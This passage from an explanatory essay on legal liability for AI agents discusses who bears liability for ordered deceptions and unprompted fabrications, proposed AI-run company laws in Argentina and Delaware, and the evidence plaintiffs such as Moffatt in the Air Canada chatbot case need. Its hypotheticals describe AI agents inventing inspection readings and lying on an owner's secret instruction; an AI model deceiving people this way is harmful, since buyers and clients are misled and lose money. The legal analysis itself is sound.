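When a principal orders a deception, the best rule is probably to hold the principal liable, along with the provider if it knew or had good reason to know. Splitting liability between the provider and the user makes more sense for fabrications that nobody ordered, because the provider can make them rarer and the user can catch many of the rest.

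### Companies that AI agents run

Air Canada's argument failed because a chatbot is not a legal person. Two governments are considering changes that could give some AI systems a legal entity of their own. Hadfield and colleagues describe President Javier Milei's bill before the Argentine Congress for an "A-corp", which humans would create and own but only AI agents would operate. In July 2026, Delaware introduced a similar proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

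Supporters of legal personhood for AI agents can point out that an AI-run company could sign contracts, pay taxes and appear in court, and that other businesses might be more willing to deal with an agent they could sue for breaking an agreement. Hadfield and colleagues are not convinced that this requires a new kind of legal person, because the law can already hold people and companies accountable for what their agents do. They also warn that someone could evade liability by shifting it to an agent.

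If the inspection business became an AI-run company with $2,000 in the bank and sold the couple a report with invented readings, they could win $30,000 in court and collect $2,000 at most. An ordinary limited company can be just as poor, but some person there normally has to write or order the false report, and that person is liable for their own fraud. An AI-run company may have no such person. The owner would still be liable if he had secretly told the agents to lie, but the couple would have to prove it.

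An AI-run company could therefore reward the behaviour Oliver worries about, in which an owner gives up control and becomes harder to sue. Without safeguards, a principal could easily avoid liability by creating a company with few assets. Legislators could prevent much of this by requiring the company to hold enough money or insurance to cover likely claims, or by making its owners pay any shortfall. Courts can sometimes disregard a company that its owners use as a front, but proving that is slow and expensive.

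### What a name adds to a claim

Moffatt did not have to find out who operated the chatbot, because it was on Air Canada's own website, but still needed other evidence to win. A screenshot showed what the chatbot had said, and the airline's policy page showed that it was wrong. Moffatt's quick refund application supported the claim of having relied on the chatbot, and the ticket prices helped establish the loss.

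The couple with the leaking roof are in a similar position. A signature on the report gives them a defendant. To prove that the report was false, they need a roofer who can say that the leak was there on the day of the supposed inspection. They need the owner's instructions or the inspector's diary to show fault, and they must convince the court that they would have paid less or not bought the house if they had known. They also need a bill for the repairs. Plaintiffs who prove all of this may still collect nothing, as the voters who sued Steve Kramer discovered, and a government may be immune even when it is identified.

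Identifying the defendant also helps a claimant because a court can demand the defendant's records and draw conclusions if it doesn't produce them. Moffatt's only evidence of the bereavement fare was a figure of about $380 from a phone call with the airline. Air Canada was in the best position to give the correct figure but offered no evidence, so the tribunal inferred that any evidence the airline had would not have helped its case, and accepted Moffatt's figure. The couple could use the same principle if the inspection company refused to hand over its agent's instructions.
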